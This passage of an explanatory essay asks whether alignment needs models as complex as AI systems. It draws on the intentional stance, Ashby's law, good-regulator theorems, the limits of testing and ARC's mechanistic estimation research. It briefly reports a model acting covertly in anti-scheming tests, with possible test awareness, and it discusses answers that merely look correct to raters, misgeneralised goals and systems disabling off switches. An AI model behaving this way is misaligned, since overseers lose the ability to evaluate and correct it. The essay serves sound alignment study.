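The 10-bit difference for the direct route puts the odds that the triangle is an agent at about 940 to 1. Even the slow route looks more like an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explain the path poorly. For the random moves, the formula gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But a plain list of 100 moves takes only 200 bits, so neither description passes Dennett's test. The formula assumes that the system is either an agent or a device, so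 a high probability means only that one description is better than the other.

The lengths of the agent descriptions also leave out the route planner. A planner combined with a goal is itself a program that turns inputs into outputs, which makes it a device. Orseau and colleagues note that if running time isn't counted, as it isn't for K, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a fixed interpreter. A goal therefore shortens the description a great deal only for a modeller who already has the planner. People have one in their own ability to make decisions, which the chess player uses when she imagines being her opponent.

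If the measure counts running time, the opposite problem appears and almost everything may look like an agent, because the time needed for planning counts against device descriptions but not agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals to compensate.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only pick the one that looks best, so the guess doesn't depend on who is moving. But the weak player can still expect Kasparov to win.

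*Vingean uncertainty* names this situation after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yet people become more sure of the final result as they become less sure of the program's next move, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*.

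Suppose a weak player gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn, and a machine called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player gives the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because an unexpected move from Deep Blue probably means that its search found something the player missed, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

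The result also takes far fewer bits to specify than the moves. If one side has 20 legal moves on each turn and the observer has no idea which it will choose, recording 40 of its moves takes about 173 bits. The result takes at most 1.6 bits, since there are only three possibilities. Knowing the goal shortens the record of the moves too. Dennett estimates that an observer who takes the intentional stance can usually rule out 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave two out of 20 and cut the record to 40 bits.

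Both chess players want to win, so the goal alone does not predict the result. The model also has to include competence, which chess players summarise in a single number, the Elo rating. Someone rated 400 above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the points. The rules of chess, the goal of winning and a rating for AlphaZero would take a few thousand bits to write down, whereas AlphaZero itself has tens of millions of weights. That short description would be enough to bet correctly on nearly all of AlphaZero's games against people, though nobody could use it to find AlphaZero's next move.

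One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce each way off each bumper can work out that it will reach the bottom, whereas knowing how likely Kasparov is to make each move would not show that he will win. The reason is the same one that prevents move probabilities from distinguishing Deep Blue from RandomBlue.

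A third commenter saw nothing mysterious in either case and compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. To predict when the heating will come on, you would need to know the weather and how many people will be in the room. The temperature is easy to predict because the thermostat responds to whatever changes the temperature. If that is right, predictable results are a sign of feedback and do not require much intelligence.

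### Do intelligence and predictability trade off?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect in *Pessimism about AI Safety* that the more intelligent a system is, the less predictable it must be. If a less intelligent system could easily predict a more intelligent one, they argue, the latter would not be so intelligent. They consider prediction more fundamental than alignment, because nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will work towards.

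This is the argument about Deep Blue, applied to moves. A stronger player's victories are easier to predict even though its moves are harder to guess, so the argument does not apply to results. Unpredictable moves are also not a sign of greater intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a person but still unpredictable, because it searches among strategies that people find hard to handle.

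Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate part of this reply. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, and that it's enough to predict whether the outcomes fall within an acceptable set, such as those in which humanity survives. But they deny that knowing the system's goal is enough to make this prediction. If the goal is only a summary of what the system does, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, using it to predict behaviour would be circular. If the system acquired the goal in training, it may not be the one the developers intended. They grant that building a goal in directly would solve the problem, but call this a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of system they have in mind.

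The charge of circularity is too strong. Kasparov's record summarises his past games, so people can use it to predict the result of his next one. The doubt about goals acquired in training is much harder to answer.

Their more general argument starts from the idea that no intelligent system can be certain how it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple method could predict with certainty whether a system's decisions were safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and know the answer in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist.

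This argument is also much weaker once we distinguish moves from results. Before a game, Kasparov can be confident that he will try to win, but he still has to do all the thinking about which moves to choose. Similarly, a system might know that it will choose a safe action and still have to work out which one. The argument does apply if the system also has serious reasons to consider unsafe actions, and anyone predicting that the system is safe has to establish, among other things, whether it has such reasons.

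Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument does not rule out predictions that are highly probable but not certain. For example, a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through. But they argue that when human survival is at stake, a probable prediction needs a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to provide one for systems that are likely to be generally intelligent.

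### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

Any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way, but stating this goal takes as long as listing the behaviour, so it fails the compression test. The test cannot distinguish between short goals that fit equally well. For example, a drive to the airport may look just like a drive to the hotel next door until the last junction. When Orseau and colleagues' triangle changed direction, their formula soon ruled out the balloon it had been heading for, but for several steps did not show which of the other three was the new goal.

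More observations usually settle such cases, though Dennett argues that they need not. He returns to Brown and Jones, who now have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts are mostly the same and predict her behaviour about equally well over the long run, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right about this, Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and each can treat his own misses as noise. Two small models with the same average accuracy can therefore give different predictions in the case that matters most.

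Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which two possible goals predict different behaviour only after a distribution shift. Engineers successfully train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot may have learned to solve labyrinths or to prefer red ground. Both goals are short to describe and predict the same moves in the labyrinth. But if the robot later gets hold of red paint, it may start painting the floor. The example is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases occur. It shows why more data from the labyrinth would not reveal which goal the robot learned, because the two goals predict different behaviour only in situations that never arise there.

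A shorter description of past behaviour is therefore not enough for prediction. According to McAllister, Dennett proposed two criteria for telling real patterns from spurious ones: economy of description and projectability, meaning that the pattern carries over to new cases. The two goals describe the robot's behaviour equally economically, but nobody can tell from its behaviour in the labyrinth which one is projectable.

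Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objects more broadly that the success of the intentional stance in familiar cases does not justify predictions about unprecedented ones. The strength of this objection depends on why the stance works. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* discusses Dennett's explanation that evolution shaped humans to believe and want roughly what they ought to, much as engineers built thermostats to keep rooms at the right temperature. Training also selects AI systems for success, which gives some reason to extend the stance to them. But it selects only for success in situations that occur during training, so it would not let us predict what the robot will do with red paint.

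A better reply is that people already use the stance for chess programs far stronger than themselves, even in new positions. But they have more evidence than the programs' past victories. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched and scored positions, so they had good grounds to expect it to try to win from any position. Nobody writes a language model's goals in this way, so comparable grounds would have to come from evidence about the inside of the trained network.

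## Does steering a system require a model as large as the system?

A driver can keep a car on the road without knowing where each piston will be a second from now. Alignment also aims to steer a system, which may take a much smaller model than predicting everything the system does. How small the model can be depends on what could push the system off course and how far off course it can safely go.

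### Enough responses for the disturbances

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome within bounds, such as a thermostat or a pilot.

Suppose a heater has three settings and an unheated room can settle at six different temperatures, depending on the weather. The table gives the room's temperature in °C for each combination of setting and weather.

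| Temperature without heating | Heater off | Half power | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 11 | **17** |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | **20** |
| 11 | 11 | **17** | 23 |
| 14 | 14 | **20** | 26 |
| 17 | **17** | 23 | 29 |
| 20 | **20** | 26 | 32 |

Someone who always chooses the setting in bold can keep the room at either 17 or 20°C. Nobody could do better with three settings. The six temperatures in each column are all different, so any one temperature appears at most once per column, or three times in all. Six kinds of weather must therefore lead to at least two temperatures. In general, with D disturbances and R responses,

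number of different outcomes ≥ D / R,

provided that no two disturbances lead to the same outcome when the response is the same. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety.

The heater would need six settings to hold the room at exactly 20°C. If anything from 14 to 20°C will do, two settings are enough (off, and one that adds 9 degrees). Someone who only wants to stop the pipes freezing doesn't need a heater. The heater also needs no extra settings for disturbances that don't affect the temperature, such as which of a thousand records the tenants play.

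The law concerns the number of responses a regulator needs, and a regulator with many responses may still have a short rule for choosing among them. Noise-cancelling headphones need about as many responses as there are sounds to cancel, but their rule is roughly to play the opposite of whatever the microphone picks up. A modeller with little capacity can use a rule like that, but not a long list of responses with no pattern.

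### Must a good regulator be a model?

Ashby later worked with the engineer Roger Conant on the theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The theorem is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that a regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. If regulators did need a complete model, nobody could steer a system well when its K exceeded their capacity.

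In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator may choose its response partly at random. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

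To see why, suppose the regulator uses two responses in the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by favouring whichever one is already more common overall, so it is not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators keep the surplus responses and so are not models in their sense, but they consider these regulators unnecessarily complex.

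Their "model" is the function h. In the heating example, h maps six kinds of weather to three settings. It could also be constant, as when the best response is always to leave the heater off. Since each state has only one response, the best regulator never needs more responses than the system has states, and the theorem does not require its responses to vary at all.

Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant, and the good outcome is a hit. A hunter who never loads the gun always misses, so the entropy of the outcome is zero.

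Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition of a model is so broad that it covers systems that use no model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a device that copies the state would count as a model. In his first repair, the regulator receives only some data X about the state and is optimized for the best average outcome. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from X and chose its response using those probabilities alone. It need not calculate them, because a lookup table could produce the same responses.

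In Wentworth's main result, the regulator also has a memory. It receives X, stores something about it, and only later receives a second piece of information that determines its task. Similarly, a caretaker might inspect a building in the morning, write the shortest possible notes, and find out in the evening what the job is. If the job is always to set the heating, one number may be enough. But if it could be anything from mending a leak to evacuating the building, the notes must include every observation that might affect how to do any of those jobs.

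Wentworth proves that if the range of tasks is rich enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal decisions contains exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the data X. The range is rich enough if, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities, at least one task requires different actions. A regulator may need to store much less if its range of tasks is narrow or its decisions can be slightly worse than optimal. A further version, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, lets the outcome depend on chance as well as on the state and the response.

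Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. They call something a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps conditions within a chosen range indefinitely, such as a room's temperature between 19 and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently with what it senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, as with the intentional stance. The beliefs can be as trivial as "the room is somewhere between 19 and 25°C", so this theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the regulator either.

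### How much the regulator and the world must share

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, restates the slogan using Kolmogorov complexity. The world W and the regulator R are programs that exchange outputs for a fixed number of steps and produce a record x, such as a log of room temperatures. Regulation succeeds if it makes the record simpler. If the record has a complexity of b with the regulator off and a with it on, the improvement is Δ = b − a. The regulator contains a model of the world to the extent that the two programs share information:

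M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

Ruffini proves that for any world and regulator that would produce x,

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. P is the probability that this particular pair produced the record, if every extra bit in a pair's shortest description makes it half as likely beforehand.

The proof assumes that both programs are deterministic and that nothing outside them interferes. Nobody can compute K, so researchers have to estimate the complexities with compression software. Simplicity also does not guarantee a good result, since a faulty air conditioner that held a bedroom at a steady 2°C would count as a good regulator.

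Ruffini also concludes that M is very unlikely to fall far short of Δ, with a probability of at most about 2^(−k) for a shortfall of k bits. M cannot be much larger than K(R), so if this is right, a regulator would almost always have to be about as long as the complexity it removes, and a modeller with little capacity could rarely remove much.

That conclusion does not follow, because the proved bound applies to one pair at a time and there may be very many pairs. Suppose a world contains the results of a million coin tosses and prints them one by one, but prints only zeros while someone holds down an off switch. A regulator that holds down the switch needs only a very short program, so Δ is about a million bits while M is tiny. There are 2^1,000,000 such worlds, one for each series of tosses. Each has a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), as the theorem requires, but together they are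 not improbable.

### A thermostat in a large building

No one could exactly describe all the air in an office block, where hundreds of people open windows and switch on computers. A thermostat can still keep the building comfortable with one temperature reading and the rule "heat when it is too cold, stop when it is warm enough". It needs no information about where the heat went, because the reading combines the effects of every open window and computer.

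An on/off thermostat lets the temperature drift up and down a little. The internal model principle, a standard result in control theory that Ruffini compares with his own, states what a controller needs to remove such errors completely. For a large class of simple systems, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. If the disturbance is a constant loss of heat, a running total of past errors is enough. If the disturbance rises and falls regularly each day, the controller needs a component that oscillates with the same period. It needs only enough information about the building to avoid making the temperature unstable.

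The drawback of the thermostat's simplicity is that it acts only after the temperature has changed. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and illustrate it with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, its muscles and liver generate more heat, but the blood has to cool first. When icy air blows on the cow, however, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its temperature rises without first falling. A regulator that has to prevent even the first error must recognise the error's causes, so it usually needs a larger model. People could use feedback to correct an AI system that writes slightly dull reports, but feedback would come too late if the system's first serious mistake were a catastrophe.

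### How large is the target?

A thermostat's target is a single number, whereas an advanced AI system might have to respect everything people care about. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), Q Home argues that this target is smaller than it looks, because people by default care only about variables they could, in principle, easily comprehend or optimise. Q Home reasons that people could not have come to value things they had no way to comprehend or influence, and that new values grow out of older, simpler ones. For example, someone may care about a diamond, but is less likely to care about one atom inside it and very unlikely to care about quantum entanglement between its atoms and those of other objects.

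If this is right, an AI system could avoid a lot of harm without a detailed account of human values, by affecting the world only in ways that people can easily understand. For example, it would be allowed to make cars pink by painting them, but not to steer individual water droplets in the air to create the illusion of pink cars.

One commenter objected that people pursued delicious food for thousands of years without understanding its chemistry or their own brains. Q Home replied that people can know some foods taste better than others without knowing why. Another objection is that what is simple for an AI system may not be for a person. A system that started with no technology might find it easier to manipulate people than to build the supply chain for pink paint.

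Q Home answers that designers can choose a scale of simplicity that starts with what people easily understand. But this requires an AI system whose concepts are expressed in a special language that lets people measure how complex each concept is. Q Home does not know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, and intends it only for systems that carry out limited tasks.

Some people who are pessimistic about alignment expect human values to be enormously complex. They argue that intelligence may be simple at its core, since it amounts to searching for the actions that best achieve some goal. Human values, by contrast, seem to be a jumble of conflicting drives with so many special cases that fully comprehending them might take a mind much larger than a human one. On this view, even one person's values might be more complex than that person's whole brain.

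The K of a person's values can be much larger than the K of their brain only if values include something from outside the brain, such as what the person would conclude after years of new experiences and arguments with other people. If values are the judgements the person would make today about any case put to them, a program that simulated their brain would reproduce all of them, so their K could be at most slightly larger than the brain's, even though nobody could list them all.

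Many tasks need only a small part of a full model of the system. Q Home points out that a rule against killing people or interfering with their brains does not depend on what separates good films from bad ones. Such a rule allows more outcomes than an instruction to create the best possible world, and by Ashby's law, a controller usually needs fewer responses when more outcomes are acceptable. But even such a rule has borderline cases, and a system that searches hard for ways to complete its task may find them.

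### Options for which people have no concepts

Bounds work only if people can tell which outcomes fall inside them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent system would have options that human concepts fit poorly or not at all. People cannot give examples of options they could never think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests.

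In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms and release them next to ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from a colony but cannot develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

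Q Home's proposal could have a similar drawback, since an AI system might have to give up a cure that works in ways nobody understands. One of Q Home's own examples is a partial answer. A patient who knows nothing about the body can still understand a doctor who says that a treatment is necessary to avoid dying. This helps when an unfamiliar treatment has a familiar outcome.

It doesn't help when the outcome itself is strange. In Conitzer's last story, a council of humans decides that ants would probably want to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster. We can't tell from what ants want whether this would be good for them.

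Conitzer's analogy doesn't show that AI systems will ever be so far ahead of people. He says a superintelligent system might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, but he sees little reason to be confident of this. People, unlike ants, can learn new concepts from explanations, but Conitzer points out that after a century they still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. He doesn't think aligning extremely capable systems is hopeless, but he expects current methods to be more useful for less capable ones.

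### Designed systems and found systems

Conitzer acknowledges another weakness in his analogy, which is that people create AI. An ecologist has to study a forest as it is, but an engineer who finds a system too hard to steer can build a different one. Rails keep a train on course, so its driver doesn't need a steering wheel. The world with the off switch contained a million bits but was just as easy to control, because its designer made it respond to the switch. A real off switch is useful only if the system can't disable it and somebody notices the problem in time.

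Developers have only part of this advantage with a neural network. They choose its architecture, its training data and what the training rewards. They can also restrict the finished network, for example by letting it answer questions but not send emails. But they leave the weights to the training process, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to mate but not which genes each puppy inherits.

Ruffini and Castaldo (2026), in *Pattern, Persist*, argue that evolution never gave any animal an objective, and that people should align AI systems mainly by designing the environment that selects them instead of specifying the right objective. They also present the good regulator slogan as a theorem, but the results above support it only if trivial models count. Their argument about selection does not depend on the slogan, but it has another weakness, which is that an environment selects whatever succeeds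 in it, including behaviour nobody intended.

Still, developers can steer a trained network with very little information. If people rate 100,000 of its answers as good or bad, the ratings contain at most 100,000 bits, about 38 million times less than Mistral Large 4 could store. This can be enough because the network has already learned from its training text what, say, a polite answer looks like. The ratings only have to pick out that behaviour from the network's others, so people need to supply an amount of information closer to K(target | network) than to K(network).

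But as with the robot in the labyrinth, more than one goal can fit the ratings, such as giving correct answers and giving answers that only look correct to the raters. One more rating might distinguish the two, but someone would first have to find a question on which they lead to different answers and notice which answer is wrong.

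## Can inspecting a neural network replace models of its behaviour?

If two goals lead to the same answers on every question anyone has asked, researchers could try to tell them apart by inspecting the network. Step 3 of the argument leaves this out because it assumes that an approximate model must be a model of behaviour. How much this omission matters depends on what behavioural tests can show and how well researchers can predict a network's behaviour from its weights.

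### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers give a system 10,000 tasks, each drawn independently from the tasks it will meet in use, and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 per cent. A system with that failure rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, the testers would need about three billion tasks without a failure.

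The bound also no longer applies after a distribution shift. A system might always fail on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of the tasks the testers draw from. There is a 90 per cent chance that their 10,000 test tasks include no such request. If it later makes up one in 100 of the system's tasks, a billion uses will produce ten million failures, over 30 times as many as the bound seemed to allow. The bound also covers only the average failure rate, which counts a catastrophic failure the same as a harmless one.

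Some models also recognise when they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that when Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to act covertly, its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They could not rule out that the model's awareness of the tests caused part of the fall.

Tests are much more informative when the system fails them. One failure shows that failure is possible, and people can act on it without understanding the weights. For example, if a company's tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within its permissions, the company can call off the release. The decision is harder if the tests find nothing, because the company then has to judge how much to rely on those results.

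### The same score from different mechanisms

*You Are What You Eat* gives a reason to look beyond test scores, however many there are. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but calculate their answers in essentially different ways, so they may respond differently to inputs unlike that data. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data do not single out one solution. The paper attributes such differences to the networks' algorithms and concludes that anyone who cares how networks behave in new situations must study those algorithms.

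It also explains why training might settle on the wrong solution. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives each solution a score of roughly

nℓ + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average error per example, λ measures its complexity and the logarithm is natural. Learning favours the solution with the lower score. The formula resembles a two-part description, with nℓ as the cost of the data once the model is known and λ log n as the cost of the model.

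A simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one until there is enough data. If its average error is 0.001 higher but its λ is 10 lower, it scores better up to about 117,000 examples. *You Are What You Eat* suggests that the simple solution might be misaligned and roughly fit the examples, while the intended behaviour is more complicated.

This is a possible mechanism, but the paper gives no example of it making a real system dangerous. The formula comes from Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single setting step by step. It is a hypothesis that the two methods favour similar solutions. The formula also doesn't imply that the simpler solution is the bad one. It does show that more tests of the same kind may be a poor way to find out which solution a network has learned, and that a description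 of the network's mechanism could be useful even if it left out a lot.

### Proofs about a small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to measure how useful a description of those algorithms is. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, then tried to prove that the networks were accurate.

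A network that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy but takes a long time and doesn't explain how the network works. Nobody could finish such a proof for a language model with 100-token prompts. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once by using facts about the weights, such as that they make the network attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output.

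The shorter proofs usually guaranteed lower accuracy, because a proof that replaces a calculation with a general statement has to allow for the worst case that the statement permits. The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to better guarantees for proofs of a given length.

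The main obstacle was noise. Besides the parts that did the task, the weights contained many small irregularities without any pattern. In practice, these mostly cancel, but a short proof can't show this, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push in the same harmful direction. These allowances add up across the network and can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

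The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan that avoids this obstacle by aiming for an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. The center wants to estimate how often a network would produce outputs that a separate detector program classifies as catastrophic, and then train the network to minimise that estimate.

In a simplified example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Running the network on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ of them to see one catastrophe, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

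Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) call an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal view, illustrates this with the question of how many numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do. A pollster would estimate 60 per cent for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator might start from the assumption that half of all numbers do and that no number is evidence about any other. The 100 checks would then change its estimate by only about one part in 100 million.

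This apparent rigidity is useful with a network that might behave well only on the inputs people are likely to check, although the estimate would be badly wrong if the starting assumption were badly wrong. If the estimate is wrong, the researchers expect there to be a reason, and they want to give the estimator that reason as advice.

Their central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts it informally: whatever people can estimate by random sampling, a mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate at least as well. More precisely, for every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation, such that with this explanation the estimator

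- takes about as long as running the network on N inputs, for any N
- has an average squared error no greater than that of sampling N random inputs.

The explanation can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. An early version of the principle allowed an explanation that just contained the answer, so the Alignment Research Center requires the estimator to do well on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network. Nobody can yet prove or refute the principle, because the word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

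The intuition behind the principle is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary digits as input. A simple calculation suggests that it should output 1 half the time, but it does so only 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps only the first ten digits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for about 502 of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that the other 90 digits don't matter, the estimator could check all 1,024 cases. If it had time for only 512, it would do just slightly better than sampling, which is why the general principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

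Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the programs' strategies, without having them play.

The explanation is a mechanistic model that no person is meant to keep in mind. According to the Alignment Research Center, it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. A computer would use it to calculate a number. The plan is consistent with step 1, because the computer has room for the model and the person only has to remember the number. But it conflicts with step 3, because the person would be relying on a model of the network's parts.

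### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues showed that the plan works for one kind of network, a multilayer perceptron whose weights are all random, as they are before training starts. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The task was to estimate the network's average output over random inputs.

Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any actual input. The description consists of cumulants, which include the average of each unit's activity, its variance and the correlations between pairs of units. Higher cumulants describe relationships among three or more units, and the method includes more of these when a more accurate answer is needed.

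For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The team proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, if ε is small enough compared with 1/n. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

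The advantage was greater for rare events, which sampling estimates poorly. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has an average squared error of about p/N. Guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. With 5,695 samples, sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. With a similar amount of calculation, the new method had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

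Even for random networks, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on those with eight hidden layers. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method often takes longer on an actual computer, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. The Center has since launched a public contest to improve on the method.

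### The step to trained networks

A random network doesn't do anything useful, so the method will matter for safety only if it also works on trained networks. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and the center expects this to be much harder. In a wide random network, the higher cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make a few of them very important, and the method would need a way to identify those few.

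One idea is to find a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. This is again a two-part description, with the distribution as structure and the particular weights as noise. The length of the distribution's description is close to what sophistication measures. For AlphaZero, the explanation might be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow training recipe and moving to longer, faster ones. The Alignment Research Center researcher who suggests this calls many of these ideas half-baked and says the team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

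Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. The same researcher explains that most cryptographers believe a programmer could scramble any program, including a neural network, so well that reading it would reveal nothing in a reasonable time beyond which outputs it gives for which inputs. Inspecting such a network would be no better than testing it. Nobody claims that ordinary training scrambles a network to this extent, but the possibility is one reason the researchers want to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

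People also cannot predict everything that will happen in use from the weights alone. The weights do not contain the number of people who will ask for help with homework, for example, so someone has to measure it. The researcher sees no danger in using samples for this, because no training process has shaped people's requests to fool an observer. The method also needs a definition of a catastrophe, and a detector program that is less capable than the network may miss the most sophisticated catastrophes. Even if the whole plan succeeded, it would only give people a better way to find out how often a behaviour would occur, and they would still need to describe the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

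### Networks that would fit in anyone's memory

Researchers disagree about how completely they should aim to understand neural networks. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred partial methods that it could test on practical safety problems. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) favours complete understanding, and suggests that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge networks and too little on fully understanding small ones.

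*AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network the researchers describe in detail has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers. They worked out from the weights that two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network goes wrong only when the two input numbers are extremely close. From this they calculated an error rate of one in 13,000, very near the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

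The researchers also have a test for whether an explanation is complete, which they call surprise accounting. They add up the bits of surprise in the explanation itself and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into choosing the weights. For the ten-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits:

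| What the explanation has to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of two quantities is larger, in four cases | 4 |
| That two quantities are nearly equal, in two cases | 22 |

The same approach soon fails for deeper networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially. An explanation that lists them all would be far longer than the weights themselves.

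The largest network that the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers identified what some of its 16 hidden units do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number so far, and several calculate the largest number with one item left out. Most of the other units are densely connected and don't fit the pattern. The center would regard a method for estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling as a major breakthrough.

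At 32 bits per parameter, the whole network takes up fewer than 14,000 bits (Mistral Large 4 has about 2.4 billion times as many parameters). By the earlier rough estimate, a specialist has room for about 5,000 networks as small as this one, so step 2 of the argument doesn't apply to it. Anyone can run it, but the experts still can't explain why it works as well as it does, so a shortage of memory can't be the only reason people struggle to understand neural networks.

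### Is there a simpler design to find?

People who hope to understand large networks often assume that a simpler design is hidden in the weights. Participants in an online debate about alignment disagree about whether such a design exists.

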